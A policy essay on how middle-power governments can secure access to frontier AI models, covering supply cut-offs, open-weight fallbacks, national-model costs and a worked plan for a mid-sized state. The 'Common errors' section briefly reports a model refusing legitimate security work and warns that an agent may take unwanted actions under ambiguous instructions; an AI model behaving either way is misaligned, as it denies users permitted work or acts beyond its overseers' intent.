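Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with the major developers. These would set out what the government gets and guarantee terms for private firms' own contracts. OpenAI already makes deals with whole countries, but most of these deals are too small to supply an economy. Woodward and Rogoyski would copy the agreements that countries use to secure energy supplies. They want published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if supply stops.

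A contract with a developer can't guarantee access that the developer's government may forbid. In June, Anthropic was legally required to switch off its models, a case that customers' plans for an ordinary supplier failure didn't cover. Companies that used the models through a large cloud provider lost them at the same time, because the order bound the developer regardless of who resold its models. Buying one model through two clouds therefore doesn't provide a second supplier. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada had gained access to Mythos earlier in June.

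Only an agreement with Washington can deal with delayed or blocked access to the most powerful models. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, wants trusted allies to get priority access to these models. Failing that, it suggests tiered access, with stronger models for security agencies and vetted defenders than for the public. Independent experts would examine claimed jailbreaks, so that a government would block a model only on evidence others could check. Australia had waited two months for Mythos Preview. Priority access would shorten such delays at almost no cost, but a later administration could withdraw it.

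Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe had been allied with Washington for decades but still built its own system, Galileo, because no assurance of access was fully credible. The comparison explains why allies want their own AI, but it makes building one look too easy, because a model used in a contest has to keep up with rival models, while a navigation system only has to work well enough to be useful.

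Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by buying from several sides. In a comment on Mythos four months later, Chatham House narrowed the choice to alignment or coordination. An aligned country offers a superpower's companies energy, data or favourable treatment in return for models. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, with capital and energy to offer, but had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

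Chatham House prefers coordination, because even an aligned country has no guarantee of getting the best models in a crisis. It wants middle powers to share information about threats through the existing network of AI safety institutes, set up cross-border response teams, and prepare private channels to Washington and Beijing, perhaps through Switzerland or Singapore. Middle powers could also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which need customers' trust and have their own reasons to avoid a widespread breakdown.

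Coordination of this kind would give governments earlier warnings and a stronger voice, but they would still need a model. Alignment gives them access to one, though they may lose it. A country can combine the two by buying frontier access from American companies and sharing the cost of a fallback with its neighbours. Canada seems to be trying this. In October it was about to complete an agreement for access to the EU's 12 supercomputers, according to The Korea Times' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership and wider alliance* (2026). Donald Trump had suggested that Canada's wider plan to become an associate member of the EU could be a "hostile act", and had threatened Europe with tariffs over it. The United States buys 71.7 per cent of Canada's goods exports, so Canada may lose far more in trade by coordinating with others than it pays for its share of the computers.

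### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several modest protections because none covers everything. They want governments to negotiate access guarantees and small countries to pool their hardware. Organisations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and also have an open-weight model running at home. Governments and organisations should all train people to test and run models, and keep up the basic security work that stops most break-ins.

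Using suppliers from both producer countries would mean sending some work to servers in China, which many governments won't do with sensitive documents. They can get much of the same protection by running a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, where it sends nothing back unless someone sets it up to.

The main expense is hardware, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a country that wants to run AI for government and critical infrastructure domestically. Testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year, and adapting an open model to a national language or a priority field would cost a few million each time. These are their own order-of-magnitude estimates, in a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, but chip prices suggest they are about right. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (AI chips)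 to run Kimi K3. Large clusters cost $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so one such installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million. $100 million would buy 30 to 50 of these installations, before electricity and staff.

A country should also keep its own copy of the weights. ORF Middle East notes that DeepSeek released V4 in April under the MIT licence, which allows this. In July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A ban could stop the websites and American cloud services that most people use to reach these models from offering them. It couldn't disable a copy on a ministry's own computers, although that copy would become outdated.

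Woodward and Rogoyski defend these measures against critics who say export controls on software fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls fail slowly, and that a country without the best models for months or years suffers in the meantime. They would welcome a plateau in AI's hacking ability, which some people expect and which would make an older model good enough for longer. But they think it imprudent to plan on one, since earlier forecasts of a plateau have repeatedly come too soon.

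The objection that June was an aberration is harder to dismiss, because commercial pressure on Washington is strong and Fable was back within three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They wrote that in August, and events in the autumn supported it. Washington stopped American developers from sharing new models with Britain's safety institute, though it later reversed the decision. Woodward and Rogoyski also admit that an older model is "a floor, not parity". Their strategy keeps a country running after a cut-off but doesn't help much with contest tasks.

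### Whether to build a national model

Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, made the simplest case for building in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026). She said Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" to have more control over the technology and benefit more from it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, treats sovereignty as insurance because it lets a country "withstand shocks". Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned Europeans in June that their data, industries and ability to defend themselves would depend on what others allowed them to have. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, since Cohere sells an alternative, but the Fable shutdown that month supported his warning.

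A domestic model might also prevent suppliers from cutting a country off. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford University, suggests that a country's own AI capacity may increasingly deter suppliers from withholding frontier models. But a domestic model adds bargaining power only to the extent that it is better than the open-weight models the country already has.

Canada has put the most money behind a single developer. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the government will pay in stages and that Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that the investment values the company at nearly C$36 billion, so the full amount would buy about 4.5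 per cent. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, says in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* that the stake gives Canadians "a seat at the table". But a shareholder that small can't decide much alone, so the conditions probably matter more than the shares.

In June the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) acknowledged that the country was among the slowest to adopt AI at scale. The strategy published that day gave C$500 million to help businesses adopt it, according to Canadian Franchise Association's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). The Cohere stake is more than three times as large. Canada may get that money back with a profit, which it can't do with adoption grants. But the productivity experiments suggest that national income depends more on how widely people use AI than on which model they use.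 If so, Canada is putting more money into the less important problem.

Britain spreads its money more widely. Its Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million, and DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* says a start-up can get up to a million hours of chip time. Training DeepSeek-V3 took nearly three times as much in 2024, so a million hours is enough to adapt a model or train a specialised one, but not to train a large general model from scratch. A separate £180 million programme makes the government an early customer. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the programme's first contracts. They went to a company that helps the armed forces run AI on the front line and one that aims to make computing cheaper, neither of which is building a rival to Claude.

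The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia shouldn't try to build a frontier model. France, the Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested billions in domestic AI, and by mid-2026 none had a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. The centre accepts that such spending improves skills and gives a country more choice, but thinks Australia would do better to spend on minerals, data centres and specialised data, where the country has something to offer. Woodward and Rogoyski add that many national projects still depend on other countries. About 70 per cent have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

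Leicht agrees that middle powers should normally import their models, but puts the cost of a serious attempt to reach the frontier at $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on about three million Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion, partly because recruits would need compensation for the shares they gave up in American laboratories. Another $80 billion would go on cheaper electricity and other payments to keep voters' support, and most of the rest on renting computing power and taking over existing developers. The yearly spending would be about half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely participants.

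Governments can afford that and have spent more in other emergencies. The politics would be harder, because the United States could offer one member of the coalition a better deal to leave, or refuse to sell the chips. Leicht suggests responding to a chip ban by withholding European chipmaking machines, but that would use up the coalition's best bargaining tool just to keep the project alive. Even if everything went well, a frontier model might take two years, and Leicht doesn't expect governments to try.

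Leicht also sees little point in a cheaper national model that trails the frontier. If Washington keeps decisive models to itself, a second-best model won't help, and if it doesn't, importing the best model costs less. *The Future's Not Set* (guywj) replies that this all-or-nothing view risks becoming a case for doing nothing. The view does omit intermediate cases. A benefits office that loses Claude for three weeks needs a model that can read forms, and nearly any model behind the frontier will do. Leicht's own proposal to keep Mistral as a shared fallback makes sense for such an interruption.

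But a stored open-weight model can read the forms too. Suppose a country with an annual income of $1,000 billion estimates a 5 per cent chance each year of losing both frontier access and new open-weight releases for a year. If a national model would then save it 0.5 per cent of its income, compared with relying on old open-weight models, the model is worth about $250 million a year as insurance. If the old models are nearly as good and the saving is only 0.1 per cent, it is worth $50 million. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the value depends on the national model's advantage over old open-weight ones. As long as developers keep releasing good open-weight models, a national model is expensive insurance against a loss the country can already survive. It would be worth much more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights.

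Specialised models are a better choice for most countries, because they are cheap and can fill gaps that large developers ignore, such as minority languages. Cohere recently bought AISLE, whose tools had found more flaws in curl than Mythos Preview. That purchase may matter more for Canada's security than Cohere's general model. But AISLE has used Anthropic's models for some of its work, so it would have to show that its system still performs well without them.

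### An illustrative plan for a mid-sized state

A hypothetical state's government gives AI 500,000 tasks a day. Most are threshold tasks, and some are contests. A few are emergency tasks, which must continue whatever happens to suppliers or networks, even if people have to check more of the results.

| Kind of task | Examples | Jobs a day | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Translating forms, sorting letters, routine code with good tests | 400,000 | Open-weight model on domestic hardware |
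| Contest | Searching the state's own code for flaws, auditing companies that use AI to reduce their taxes, preparing trade talks | 90,000 | Frontier models from two suppliers |
| Emergency | Sorting ambulance calls, tracing a break-in, restoring power | 10,000 | Open-weight model at two domestic sites |

If each job costs 36 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, as the consultant's task did earlier, running everything on Fable would cost about $66 million a year. Under the plan, the frontier bill falls to about $12 million. The state could spend the $54 million difference each year, or roughly $215 million over four years, on domestic hardware, electricity and staff before the plan cost more than using Fable throughout. The sum is near the upper end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, so the fallback might cost the state nothing extra. This holds only for work that runs in batches. When officials have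 to wait for each answer, even a slightly better model may save enough of their time to justify its price.

Now suppose the state suddenly loses all American models for 18 days. This is harsher than the June shutdown, which left OpenAI's models and older Claude models available. The domestic hardware normally handles 410,000 jobs a day and could handle a tenth more. The loss adds 90,000 jobs a day, which is 49,000 more than the hardware can handle. The government therefore postpones about one threshold job in eight, starting with letters that have no deadline. After 18 days, 882,000 jobs are waiting. Once the American models return, the spare capacity clears them in about three weeks. A state that had put everything on a frontier model and bought no hardware would have had nearly nine million jobs to do by hand or postpone.

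Work against an opponent can continue on a weaker model, but counting finished jobs won't show how much worse the results are. The security team will miss flaws that a frontier model would have found, so it should hold back new public-facing software that isn't urgent until access returns. It will still receive fixes from Microsoft and Google, since those companies keep their models. The tax office can postpone its hardest audits, but it may not be possible to postpone trade talks.

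In the second test, supply is normal but the best open-weight model falls from six months behind the frontier to twelve. This hardly affects the threshold work, because the model on the state's computers is as good as before, and it doesn't affect the ambulance service. In normal times the contest jobs still go to frontier models, so the plan's daily results barely change.

A cut-off would do more harm if the length of task that models can do doubles every four months. The fallback would then handle tasks only an eighth as long as the frontier model's, instead of about a third. Staff would have to break contest jobs into much smaller pieces or do them by hand. The supplier could therefore ask for more in return for access, and the state should put more effort into its agreement with Washington.

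The one advantage of the longer lag is that criminals who use open-weight models are also twelve months behind the companies that repair the state's software. Even a ministry that takes 300 days to find and close a flaw would have about two months to spare.

The state should also re-sort its tasks every year, because some threshold tasks will turn into contests. Checking ordinary tax returns, for example, will become a contest once companies' advisers use better models. If a tenth of the threshold jobs changed, the frontier bill would rise from $12 million to about $17 million a year. The state could easily afford that, but a cut-off would disrupt many more jobs.

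### Common errors

Leicht worries most about governments protecting a weak national model by forcing people to use it, whether through procurement rules, tax privileges or extra regulation of foreign products. He says French officials already begin meetings by trying to log in to a domestic video service, then give up and telephone each other. With AI, the same policy would make firms less competitive, and the government might not notice for years because it would keep hearing that its own developer was making progress. He would have governments give such developers limited support that doesn't discriminate against imports, and stop if the developers keep losing money.

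Buying from domestic companies can make sense. Britain's procurement programme has companies test their technology in real settings, so a ministry can find out whether a product works before relying on it. Brookings proposes binding agreements under which middle powers buy from each other, which would give their developers dependable customers. But a binding promise to buy is dangerous if the product falls behind, so such an agreement should at least let a buyer leave when a product fails an agreed test.

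Another error is choosing a model by its benchmark scores. These don't show whether the model refuses legitimate security work, as OpenAI's newest one sometimes does, or how well it handles a country's language and forms. A ministry can learn more by comparing models blind on its own past jobs, including its fallback model. It should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes a model or its safeguards.

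The last error is having a fallback that nobody has run. Chatham House recommends reserving funds and making agreements with alternative suppliers in advance, but these steps don't show whether the software works. Instructions written for one model may fail on another. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits, so an agent that behaved well with Claude could take unwanted actions after a switch to Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski advise regular tests. The most useful test is probably to disconnect the frontier models for a full working day without warning most of the staff, then record which jobs failed, which took too long, and which purchased products depended on the missing models.
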